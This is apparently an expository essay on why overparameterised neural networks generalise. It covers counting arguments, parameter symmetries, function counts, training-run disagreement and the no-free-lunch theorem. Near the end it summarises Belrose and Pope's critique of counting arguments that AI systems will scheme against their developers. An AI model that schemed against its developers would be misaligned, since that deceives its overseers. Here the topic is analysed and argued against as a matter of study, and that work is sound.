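# Counting the ways a neural network can overfit: functions, parameter settings and the choice of measure

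## Overfitting when a network has more parameters than data

Overfitting occurs when a statistical model matches its training data but predicts badly on new data. The traditional remedy is to keep the model too small to memorise accidents in the data. Neural networks, the systems behind modern image recognition and text generation, often predict well without that remedy, even when they have far more adjustable numbers than training examples and match every example without error. A popular version of the puzzle is that most of the ways such a network could match its training data would fail on new inputs, yet training seldom ends at one of them. Whether "most" is right depends on what one counts and how much weight each item gets.

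### Networks, training and exact fit

A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. In the basic design, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a grid of weights and passes the results through a fixed nonlinear function. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, write the network as $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input (the pixel values of a photograph, say) and $\theta$ is the set of all the weights, called the network's parameters. With $\theta$ fixed, the network is a function from photographs to labels. Changing $\theta$ usually, but not always, changes the function.

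Training chooses $\theta$ with the help of $n$ example pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, such as photographs with their correct labels. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how far each prediction lies from the right answer, and training tries to make the average small:

$$\hat L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It starts from random parameters and takes many small steps of the form

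$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla\hat L(\theta_{t-1}).$$

The gradient $\nabla\hat L$ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so each step goes the opposite way, and $\eta$ sets the step's length. The method is "stochastic" because each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples instead of the full set.

The goal is for the network to be accurate on new inputs from the same source as its training data. Researchers estimate this accuracy on test data, which they keep out of training, and say that a network with low test error generalises. A network interpolates its training data, or fits them exactly, when it makes no error on them. An overparameterised network has more parameters than it needs to interpolate, so many settings of $\theta$ bring the training error to zero, and researchers cannot use that error to choose among them.

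### Fitting noise and failing on new inputs

Real data contain noise, such as mislabelled photographs, and a network that fits noisy data exactly has fitted the noise too. Bartlett and colleagues call this close fit "overfitting" whether or not it harms predictions on new data, so they can speak of "benign overfitting". Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, objects that the dictionary definition of "overfitting" already includes the harm, and prefers "benign interpolation" for the harmless case. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, adopt Curth's term. The counting arguments concern the harm, so "overfitting" without qualification here means the harmful kind.

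Suppose the labels are so noisy that even the best possible predictor disagrees with a fraction $q$ of them. A network that fits the training labels exactly has zero training error, so its test error exceeds its training error by at least $q$, however many examples it gets. Sterkenburg and colleagues use this to explain why the classical guarantees, which bound the gap between the two errors, become useless for such networks. Yet the network's test error might be barely above $q$, the lowest any predictor can achieve.

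*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) grades overfitting by how far a learning method's expected test error ends up above the lowest error that any predictor could reach. Let $R^*$ be that lowest error and $R_n$ the method's expected test error after $n$ examples. The grade compares $R_n$ with $R^*$ as $n$ increases indefinitely. The error has no upper limit when the predictions are numerical, while random guessing among $K$ classes gives an error of $1-1/K$.

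| Grade | Numerical prediction | Choice among $K$ classes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | $R_n\to R^*$ | $R_n\to R^*$ | Averaging nearby labels, with weights that become infinite at the training points |
| Tempered | $R_n$ settles at a finite level above $R^*$ | $R_n$ settles between $R^*$ and $1-1/K$ | Copying the label of the nearest training point |
| Catastrophic | $R_n\to\infty$ | $R_n\to 1-1/K$ | For numerical data, a polynomial with just enough coefficients to pass through every point |

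Tempered overfitting occurs, for example, when a classifier gives each new input the label of the nearest training example. If a tenth of the training labels are wrong, the copied label is wrong about a tenth of the time, and adding more data does not change that proportion.

Deep networks seem to be tempered as well. Mallinar and colleagues trained a large image network to tell animals from vehicles after flipping some of the training labels. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and as the training set grew it levelled off above the optimum. Networks that stopped training early, before they had fitted all the training data, appeared benign. Both terms describe behaviour with infinite data, so applying them here means extrapolating from finite experiments. The results are still evidence against both the view that fitting noise ruins a network and the view that it does no harm.

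### Polynomials through a few points

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) gives a textbook example of the classical worry about overfitting. When the data come from a degree-3 polynomial plus a little noise, a degree-8 polynomial fits the points more closely than a degree-3 one but predicts worse between them.

Noise is not essential to the problem. Take four points on the straight line $y=x$, at $x=0,1,2,3$, and suppose that the line is the truth. Every polynomial of the form

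$$p_c(x)=x+c\,x(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

passes through all four, because the added product is zero at each of them. At $x=4$ the product is 24, so $c=1$ gives a prediction of 28 where the right answer is 4. To stay within 1 of the right answer, $c$ must lie between $-1/24$ and $1/24$. The rest of the number line consists of perfect fits that fail at the very next point, and a higher degree opens more directions in which to fail.

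A learner with access to all these polynomials does not have to choose a bad one. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) adds to the loss a penalty that grows with the order of each coefficient, for example $\sum_j\gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma>1$, where $w_j$ multiplies $x^j$. All the bad fits remain possible, but they receive a larger penalty than the good ones. With $\gamma=2$, the polynomial $p_c$ with the smallest penalty has $c\approx0.014$ and predicts about 4.3 at $x=4$. Wilson used a penalty of this kind on a polynomial of degree 150, which described both simple and complicated data reasonably well and could still fit pure noise exactly.

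### Memorising random labels

The statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995 why heavily parameterised networks do not overfit, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues recall in their review of the question's history. The debate still starts from an experiment from about ten years ago that undermined one natural answer, which was that the networks were less flexible than their size suggested.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again, with the same settings. Random labels leave nothing to learn, so a network can only get them right by memorising them. One network, a small version of the Inception design with 1,649,402 parameters, gave these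 results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or randomly cropped copies of the images:

| Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

With ten classes, a test accuracy of 9.78% is about what guessing would give. Training on random labels took longer than training on the true labels by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about a million images in a thousand categories, a larger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Zhang and colleagues also corrupted increasing shares of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted every version perfectly, but test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of corrupted labels grew.

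They supported the experiment by constructing a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights that can produce any labelling of $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each. For a thousand CIFAR-sized images ($d=3072$), 5,072 weights are enough.

Both rows of the table used the same network, images and training method, so no property of those three alone, such as the range of labellings the network can represent, can explain why one run generalised and the other did not. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that SGD itself found the memorising solutions, so the explanation cannot be that SGD reaches only a small and well-behaved part of what the network can represent. The experiment does not rule out that SGD ends at such solutions only when no other kind of solution fits the labels.

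Weight decay and random cropping do not explain why the network generalises either. Adding them when training on the true labels raised its test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why networks generalise at all from how to tune a network that already does. The gain of about three points is a matter of tuning, while the first question concerns the rise from 10%, which is chance, to 86%.

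Some modern networks have too few parameters to memorize their training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) used random bit strings to estimate that GPT-type language models can store about 3.64 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters can store about 455 megabytes, much less than the text on which such models usually train. Large networks trained on modest data sets normally fit them exactly, and the counting arguments apply most directly to that case.

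Adding parameters can lower test error. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that as models grow, test error first falls, then rises to a peak where the model can only just fit the training data, and then falls again, often below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern double descent. It does not mean that larger models always generalise better, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), and it generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models, according to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025).

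### In what sense a majority?

Vardi writes that many solutions fit the training data of an overparameterised network, "but most of them do not generalize well". Zhang and colleagues make the weaker claim that some of them do not. Researchers have shown this by deliberately training networks that fit their data but fail on new inputs. Vardi's claim requires a definition of "most". Even if most networks that fit the data fail on new inputs, the counting argument for overfitting must also show that training will probably find one of them.

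Counting outcomes does not give their probabilities when some outcomes are more likely than others. Suppose a loaded die lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time. Five of the six faces are not a six, but the chance of rolling a six is still one half. A *measure* is a rule that assigns sizes to sets of possibilities. One measure on the die gives every face size 1, so the other five faces together are five times as large as the six. Another measure gives each face a size equal to its chance of landing. Since those sizes add up to 1, this measure is a probability distribution. A *prior* is a probability distribution that we choose before seeing the evidence.

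Suppose a loaded die has a 0.1 chance of landing on two, 0.1 on four and 0.5 on six. If someone rolls it and reports an even number, the chance of a six is 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, even though six is one of three possible faces. The faces correspond to the functions a network can compute, the report to the training data, and the six to a function that fits those data and also does well on new inputs. Functions that fit the training data but fail on new inputs could therefore be a large majority of those that fit and still be improbable as a group.

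Counting doesn't work for the polynomials, because infinitely many values of $c$ predict well and infinitely many predict badly. If $c$ is drawn from a bell curve around zero with standard deviation 1, the prediction at $x=4$ falls within 1 of the truth about 3% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it does so more than 99.99% of the time. The two bell curves put different measures on the same set of perfect fits.

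Wilson, who describes a prior as a weighting function on hypotheses, uses an old theorem to argue that generalisation never needed rethinking. Take a countable collection of functions and give each function $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data. For error rates, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ examples,

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}},$$

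where $R(h)$ is the error on new data and $\hat R(h)$ the error on the training data. With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, a function that fits exactly and has prior weight $2^{-1000}$ errs on at most about 8% of new inputs. At weight $2^{-100{,}000}$ the limit is 83%, which is hardly a guarantee. The number of functions appears nowhere in the formula. It comes back only if one spreads the weight evenly, because each of $N$ functions then gets $1/N$. The theorem holds for any prior, including one that favours convoluted functions, so it cannot settle which prior suits real networks and real data.

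SGD follows the slope of the loss from a starting point rather than drawing fitting networks at random, so the volume of parameter space that a kind of solution occupies does not alone fix the odds of reaching it. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes a live dispute over how much this matters. On the prevailing view, SGD has an implicit bias, meaning that the procedure itself tends to end at solutions that generalise. The rival volume hypothesis is that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that don't, so SGD is more likely to land on one of them.

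## When two networks count as the same solution

The volume hypothesis is about how much space different kinds of solution take up, so it requires a rule for when two networks count as the same solution. The strictest rule requires identical parameters. A network that stores its parameters in $B$ bits then has $2^B$ possible solutions, and changing the last digit of one weight produces a new one. But overfitting depends on the outputs a network gives for its inputs, and many parameter settings can give the same output for every input. The *parameter-function map* takes each setting to the function it computes. Looser rules group settings into fewer solutions, but the groups are seldom equal in size, so a kind of solution that is in the majority under one rule can be in the minority under another.

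### Symmetries

The layers between a network's input and output consist of hidden units. Each unit has incoming weights, a bias (a constant added to the weighted sum of its inputs), and outgoing weights that carry its result to the next layer. If two units in a layer swap places and keep their weights and biases, the network computes the same function, because the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. A layer of $N$ units has $N!$ orderings, a number with 1,167 digits when $N = 512$.

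Other symmetries depend on the nonlinear function. With tanh, for which $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$, flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, which multiplies the number of equivalent settings by $2^N$. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number $\lambda$ multiplies its result by $\lambda$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $\lambda$ cancels the effect. Each setting therefore belongs to a continuous family of equivalent ones, which complicates any attempt to measure volume.

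Treating symmetric settings as one solution greatly reduces the total number of solutions but barely changes the ratio of good ones to bad ones. If every function had $N!$ copies, dividing by $N!$ would leave that ratio unchanged. The ratio changes only when some functions have more copies than others.

### When equal functions force equal parameters

Two settings might compute the same function for reasons other than these symmetries. Sussmann settled the question in 1992 for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the theorem for a network with one input and $h$ hidden units:

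$$f(x)=d+\sum_{i=1}^{h}a_i\tanh(b_i x+c_i).$$

A setting is *reducible* if some $a_i$ or $b_i$ is zero, or if two units have the same pair $(b,c)$ or opposite pairs. A network with one fewer unit could then compute the same function, because a unit with $a_i=0$ contributes nothing, one with $b_i=0$ contributes a constant that could be added to $d$, and two units with the same or opposite pairs could be merged. Sussmann proved that a setting that is not reducible shares its function only with the $h!\,2^h$ settings that come from reordering units and flipping signs. Fefferman and Markel extended the result to deeper tanh networks in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993), under conditions that almost all settings meet.

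Reducible settings have no volume, since a weight drawn from a bell curve is never exactly zero. Farrugia-Roberts still warns against ignoring them, because training does not draw parameters at random and may favour solutions that need fewer units. The settings equivalent to a reducible one form a connected set instead of scattered points. If half the units are redundant, a path of at most seven straight segments joins any two settings that compute the same function.

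Equivalence is harder to analyze for ReLU networks, whose functions consist of flat pieces that meet at creases. With two inputs, a first-layer unit creases the function along a straight line, while creases from later layers bend where they cross earlier ones, so the pattern of creases carries information about the weights. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, used this pattern to study networks whose layers never widen from input to output. For each such architecture, they constructed a network whose weights are determined by its function. Excluding certain degenerate networks, any other network of that architecture that computes the same function has the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling. The theorem does not show that most networks have this property.

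Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended this to every ReLU design with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. Each design has a region of settings, with positive volume, where the function determines the parameters up to the two symmetries. But Grillo and Montúfar also constructed regions where further redundancy remains even though no smaller version of the network could compute the same function, so dividing by the known symmetries does not always leave one setting per function.

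The amount of redundancy can vary between parameter settings of a single network. In *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) define the functional dimension at a setting as, roughly, the number of independent ways in which tiny parameter changes alter the function. Their example has one input, two hidden units and seven parameters. In one region of parameter space, the graph of the function has two bends, two slopes and a starting height, so five numbers describe it and the other two dimensions are redundant. In another region, the output is zero up to a single bend and then rises in a straight line, so two numbers describe it and five dimensions are redundant. Grillo and Montúfar show that, in the designs they cover, the largest functional dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, because one dimension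 is lost to each unit's rescaling.

The parameter settings that compute a given function have zero volume unless the redundant dimensions make up all of parameter space. In the networks Grillo and Montúfar study, the last layer adds a bias directly to the output, so changing that bias always changes the function. With the other parameters fixed, at most one value of the output bias gives a particular function. The settings that compute that function therefore have zero volume, however many there are. Comparing solutions by volume requires either grouping functions together or using a looser standard for when two networks count as the same.

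### Bounds on the number of functions

Counting is possible if each parameter has only finitely many values. Denker, Wittner and Cooper (1987), in *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required*, sorted networks with yes-or-no inputs and outputs into "bins", one for each function. With $B$ bits of parameters there are at most $2^B$ functions. Allowing for reordered units and flipped signs brings the estimate down to about

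$$\frac{2^B}{\prod_l N_l!\,2^{N_l}},$$

where $N_l$ is the number of units in hidden layer $l$. Other coincidences between settings lower it further.

Szymanski, McCane and Albert (2018), in *The effect of the choice of neural network depth and breadth*, derived a similar bound for any nonlinear activation function. If each of $W$ parameters can take $V$ values, the number of functions is of order $V^W/\prod_l N_l!$. They then counted the functions exactly for tiny networks with one input and one output. In the table, each of twelve parameters can be −1, 0 or 1. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1.

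| Standard of sameness | One hidden layer of 4 units | Two hidden layers of 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Same parameters | 531,441 | 531,441 |
| Same up to reordering of units | 27,405 | 132,921 |
| Same outputs, sigmoid network | 2,121 | 16,169 |
| Same outputs, tanh network | 321 | 2,165 |
| Same outputs, ReLU network | 277 | 689 |

Dividing by the factorial gives only an approximate count. Dividing 531,441 by $4!$ gives about 22,143, less than the 27,405 in the table, because a setting with two identical units has fewer than 24 distinct orderings. The approximation improves when each parameter can take more values, because identical units become rarer.

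The bottom rows show how much the bound leaves out. The ReLU network with one hidden layer averages about 1,900 settings for each distinct set of outputs, far more than reordering can explain. The average doesn't show how evenly the settings are distributed across those sets of outputs.

### A network with 27 settings

A smaller network makes the distribution visible. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if

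$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b>0$$

and 0 otherwise. Each of the three parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, which makes 27 settings. There are four possible inputs and hence $2^4=16$ conceivable functions.

When $b=-1$, a single positive weight only cancels the bias, so the network outputs 1 only when both weights are 1 and the input is (1,1). That setting computes AND, and the other eight always give 0. When $b=0$, the four settings with no positive weight also always give 0. When $b=1$, the network always gives 1 if neither weight is negative.

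| Bias | Functions with several settings | Functions with one setting each |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | always 0 (8 settings) | $x_1$ AND $x_2$ |
| 0 | always 0 (4 settings) | $x_1$; $x_2$; $x_1$ OR $x_2$; $x_1$ but not $x_2$; $x_2$ but not $x_1$ |
| 1 | always 1 (4 settings) | not $x_1$; not $x_2$; neither; $x_1$ or not $x_2$; $x_2$ or not $x_1$ |

The network can compute 13 of the 16 functions. Of the 27 settings, 12 give "always 0", four give "always 1", and the other eleven each give a different function. The network cannot compute two of the missing functions, "exactly one input is 1" and its opposite, with any weights. It could compute the third, "not both", if the bias could be 2, with both weights at −1. The network has no hidden units to swap or rescale, so the known symmetries do not contribute to the imbalance.

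Now train the network on two examples, (0,0) and (1,0), both with label 0. Fifteen settings fit, and they compute four functions:

| Function | Fitting settings | Output on (0,1) | Output on (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ but not $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These four functions give every possible pair of answers on the two inputs that training left out. A learner that picked one of the four at random would be guessing on both. A learner that picked one of the 15 settings at random would answer 0 on each input with probability 13/15. It would find "always 0" with probability 12/15, which works well if that is the true function. If the true function is AND, it would find it with probability only 1/15, compared with 1/4 for the learner that picked among functions.

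Some of the imbalance comes from the rule for ties, under which a sum of exactly 0 gives output 0. If ties gave 1 instead, "always 1" would have 12 of the 27 settings and "always 0" would have four. But "always 0" is still the more common result after training when ties play no part. If the parameters range evenly over all values between −1 and 1, ties have zero volume, and "always 0" takes up 13/18 of the volume of settings that fit the training data, while AND takes up 1/18.

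### Fewer inputs, and small differences

So far, two networks have counted as the same function only if they agree on every possible input. For a network that classifies photographs, that includes every array of pixel values, and nearly all of these look like static. Two networks could agree on every photograph and still count as different functions because they disagree on static, which a test set doesn't contain. Agreement on realistic inputs is more relevant to overfitting.

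Requiring two networks to agree only on realistic inputs merges functions that the stricter rule, agreement on all inputs, keeps apart. Suppose a network's input is one number, realistically between −1 and 1, and one of its ReLU units computes $\max(0,x-1)$. The unit outputs zero throughout that range, so its outgoing weight can take any value without affecting the network's output there. At $x=2$ the unit outputs 1, so the weight does affect the network's output. Szymanski and colleagues compared outputs only at 1,001 points between −1 and 1, so the lower rows of their table use the looser rule.

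The parameters can vary even more freely if two networks need to agree only on a finite set of inputs. Grigsby and colleagues point out that on $m$ inputs, with $k$ outputs each, small parameter changes can alter the outputs in at most $mk$ independent ways. The image network that memorised random labels had 1,649,402 parameters but at most 500,000 outputs to match, ten for each of 50,000 images. At any setting, its parameters can therefore change in at least 1,149,402 independent directions without changing those outputs, to a first approximation.

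Classification researchers usually compare networks by their predicted labels, which are coarser than their outputs. A network typically produces a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. With $K$ classes and $m$ test inputs, there are at most $K^m$ labellings, even when the parameters are continuous. Small enough parameter changes don't change the labels unless there is a tie for the highest score, so the set of parameter settings that produce a labelling can have positive volume even when the set that produces an exact function has zero volume.

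Two networks can also choose the same label with different probabilities, as when both label a photograph "cat" but one gives that class a probability of 51% and the other 99%. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) notes that comparing labels registers a disagreement only when the top class changes, and so underestimates how far two functions differ. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this problem by comparing training runs by their outputs before the network picks a label.

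Another option is to treat two functions as the same if they differ by at most some tolerance $\varepsilon$. This rule does not sort functions into groups, because $f$ can be within $\varepsilon$ of $g$, and $g$ within $\varepsilon$ of $h$, while $f$ and $h$ are more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Mathematicians instead use the *covering number*, the smallest number of functions such that every function in the collection lies within $\varepsilon$ of at least one of them. A family with $p$ independent parameters typically has a covering number proportional to $(1/\varepsilon)^p$.

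If two of the polynomials $p_c$ that pass through four points on a line count as close when their predictions at $x=4$ differ by at most 1, then 24 of them cover all the values of $c$ between −1 and 1. Each covers a range of $c$ as wide as the one that gives good fits, so good fits make up 1/24 of the collection. If $c$ can run from −100 to 100, the covering number is 2,400 and the share of good fits falls to 1/2,400. A tolerance makes it possible to count the fits, but the count and the share of good ones still depend on the range chosen for $c$.

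Tolerance also affects how many bits of a parameter are worth counting. Denker and colleagues estimate that the number of useful bits in a weight grows only as the logarithm of the number of connections into its unit. Further bits multiply the number of parameter settings but add almost no new functions.

Two networks could also count as the same solution if they use the same algorithm, meaning they take the same steps to reach an answer. This standard does not fit on a scale from fine to coarse, since different algorithms can compute the same function, and it is disputed whether a network implements a determinate algorithm at all.

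### Do separately trained networks agree?

Training the same design on the same data several times, with different random seeds for the starting parameters and the order of the examples, shows how many of these possible solutions training finds. Two networks that each err on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test inputs may disagree on none of them, if they make identical mistakes, or on up to a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of them, if they never err on the same input.

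Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement rate is close to $\varepsilon$. Nakkiran and Bansal had already observed this for networks trained on separate data sets. Jiang and colleagues found only slightly less disagreement when both networks saw the same data, though one would expect much less. They trained pairs of image networks that fitted their data exactly or almost exactly, on CIFAR-10, its hundred-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, whether the two runs differed in their starting parameters or in the order of the examples. In a problem with two classes, a disagreement rate equal to the error rate means that the networks share exactly half their mistakes.

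Jiang and colleagues explain the match by *calibration*. Suppose that, for a given input, a share $p_k$ of runs predict class $k$. Two runs agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$. If the runs are calibrated as a group, class $k$ is correct with probability $p_k$ for inputs that split the runs this way. A single run is then correct with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$ as well, so disagreement equals error on average.

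Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, reproduced the work and objected that this form of calibration is so strong a condition that the equality follows almost immediately. They also found that calibration gets worse where the runs disagree more, which is where an error estimate would be most useful, and that checking calibration on new data requires the labels the method was meant to avoid. Their criticism applies to using disagreement to predict test error, but the measured disagreement is still evidence about how many functions training finds. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that this line of work does not give conditions under which separately trained models will agree.

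A much larger experiment confirms that the runs differ. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. That spread was mostly luck with the particular test images. When Jordan split the test set in two, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02%.

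The runs were about equally good but made different mistakes. The networks classified one image correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. They classified both correctly in 21.83% of runs, almost exactly the 21.97% expected if the two results were independent. Jordan found the same near-independence across almost all pairs of test images. Two runs still share many mistakes, because the same images are hard for both.

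Jordan's figures also allow a rough check on Jiang and colleagues. If a fraction $\varepsilon_i$ of runs get image $i$ wrong, independent errors give the accuracy on $n$ images a variance of

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

Jordan used this formula to calculate a standard deviation of 0.145% for the 10,000 test images, so the sum of $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$ must be about 210. The probability that exactly one of two runs gets image $i$ right is $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$, which adds up to about 420 images, or 4.2% of the test set. The average error, 5.58%, is about 1.3 times that. The two runs also disagree on images that they both get wrong in different ways, which lowers the ratio a little, into the range that Jiang and colleagues reported.

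If two networks count as the same solution only when they label every test image identically, training finds a different solution practically every time. If errors are independent across the whole test set as well as in pairs, the chance that two runs agree on all 10,000 images is below $10^{-180}$. Nearly all of the same runs would count as one solution if we allowed disagreement on one image in ten. Two labellings drawn uniformly at random from all possible labellings would agree on only about a tenth of the images, so training finds many solutions, but they are concentrated in a tiny part of the space of possible labellings. This concentration alone does not show that SGD causes it, because networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data might be just as concentrated.

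Very small changes are enough to move training from one of these solutions to another. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit of the starting parameters produced as much disagreement between trained networks as changing the random seed. Jordan reproduced the result, though it depended on how long the networks were trained.

Language models trained from different random seeds can also have similar accuracy but give different answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was generally consistent between seeds. The paper measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and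 stayed there until the end. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) likewise found that the seed markedly affected individual predictions when researchers adapted pretrained language models to particular tasks.

Larger models may settle on more similar functions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to the next piece of text, which is a finer standard than comparing the answers they choose. Models with different seeds first became more alike, then less alike. Later in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. Language models seldom fit their training text exactly, so some of these differences may reflect how well each run learned its data rather than which of many perfect fits it reached.

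## Counting every function equally

Overfitting depends only on the function a network computes, so we can count functions and ignore the parameters. Training data fix a function's outputs on the training inputs and leave its outputs on all other inputs open. If every way of filling in those other outputs gets the same weight, functions that fit the data do no better than chance on unseen inputs, on average. This result is a theorem, and overfitting is more common under this count than under the others.

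### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose there are $m$ possible inputs and $K$ possible labels, and the training data give the labels of $n$ different inputs. A function that fits must give those $n$ labels and can do anything elsewhere, so there are $K^{m-n}$ fitting functions. Now take one unseen input. If we fix its label, $m-n-1$ inputs remain to fill in, so exactly $K^{m-n-1}$ of the fitting functions give it that label. The share that gives the correct label, whatever that is, is

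$$\frac{K^{m-n-1}}{K^{m-n}}=\frac{1}{K}.$$

The same holds at every unseen input, so the functions that fit the training data have an average accuracy of $1/K$ on unseen inputs, which is what guessing would give. Adding training examples reduces the number of functions that fit, but does not raise their average accuracy on the inputs still unseen.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl, each either tasty or not. After someone has tasted six kinds, four fitting functions are left. One is right about both remaining kinds, two are right about one of them, and one is wrong about both. With $u$ unseen inputs, the number of fitting functions that get exactly $k$ of them right is

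$$\binom{u}{k}(K-1)^{u-k},$$

so as $u$ grows, almost all of them crowd around an accuracy of $1/K$.

The theorem usually appears in a different form, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. They kept the learner fixed and averaged over all possible true functions. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states that, on this average, no classifier can beat random guessing on inputs outside the training set. The proof is the same whether we compare one prediction with every possible truth or one truth with every possible prediction.

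The two forms nevertheless make different claims, one about the world and one about training. A single formula covers both. After training data $d$, let $P(f\mid d)$ be the probability that the truth is $f$, let $Q(h\mid d)$ be the probability that the learner ends up with $h$, and let $a(h,f)$ be the fraction of unseen inputs on which $h$ and $f$ agree. The learner's expected accuracy on unseen inputs is

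$$\sum_{h}\sum_{f} Q(h\mid d)\,P(f\mid d)\,a(h,f).$$

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes an expression of this kind as an inner product that measures how well the learner aligns with the actual distribution of truths. If $P$ is uniform over the functions that fit the data, the sum is $1/K$ for every learner, which is Wolpert's result. If $Q$ is uniform over them, the sum is $1/K$ whatever the truth is, which is the result a counting argument for overfitting requires. A learner can beat chance only if both distributions are uneven and favour similar functions.

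### Equal weights are a strong assumption

If every possible truth gets the same weight, the labels of different inputs are independent of each other, so even a million examples don't change the odds for the next input. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, conclude that the uniform distribution, which may look like a way of assuming nothing, amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's remark that, for endless sequences of yes-or-no outcomes, the uniform distribution gives probability 1 to the set of sequences that no computer program can generate, so anyone who adopts it is certain in advance that the world is irregular.

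Wolpert argued that the uniform distribution is still special because it is the average of all the distributions one might assume. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average weights the distributions equally, so the same objection applies to that weighting. In their view, Wolpert has to justify the uniform assumption and has not done so. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, go further, proposing to replace equal weights with a universal bias towards truths with short descriptions.

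A weaker theorem requires no assumption about how likely each function is to be the true one. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves it by drawing the true function uniformly at random, but only as a step in the proof. With two labels, the expected error on each unseen input is then 1/2. If at least half of the inputs are unseen, the expected error over all inputs is at least 1/4, so every learner has an error at least that high on some true function. Every learner therefore fails at some tasks, including some that another learner would master, but the theorem doesn't imply anything about how often a learner will encounter them.

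### The counting argument for overfitting

The objections so far concern $P$, the distribution of truths, but the counting argument for overfitting concerns $Q$, the distribution of functions that training finds. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, present this argument as a parody of an argument that AI systems will probably scheme against their developers. In outline, the overfitting argument is as follows.

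1. To generalise, a network must compute a fairly specific function on inputs outside its training data.
2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on those inputs.
3. So there are more networks that overfit than networks that generalise.
4. So, other things equal, SGD should be expected to find one that overfits.

If "networks" means functions on a finite set of inputs, the no-free-lunch count makes the third step true by an enormous margin. The fourth step follows only with a further assumption, such as that every fitting function is equally probable. Belrose and Pope argue that because the conclusion is false, we should distrust the same inference about scheming.

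### Four-digit addition

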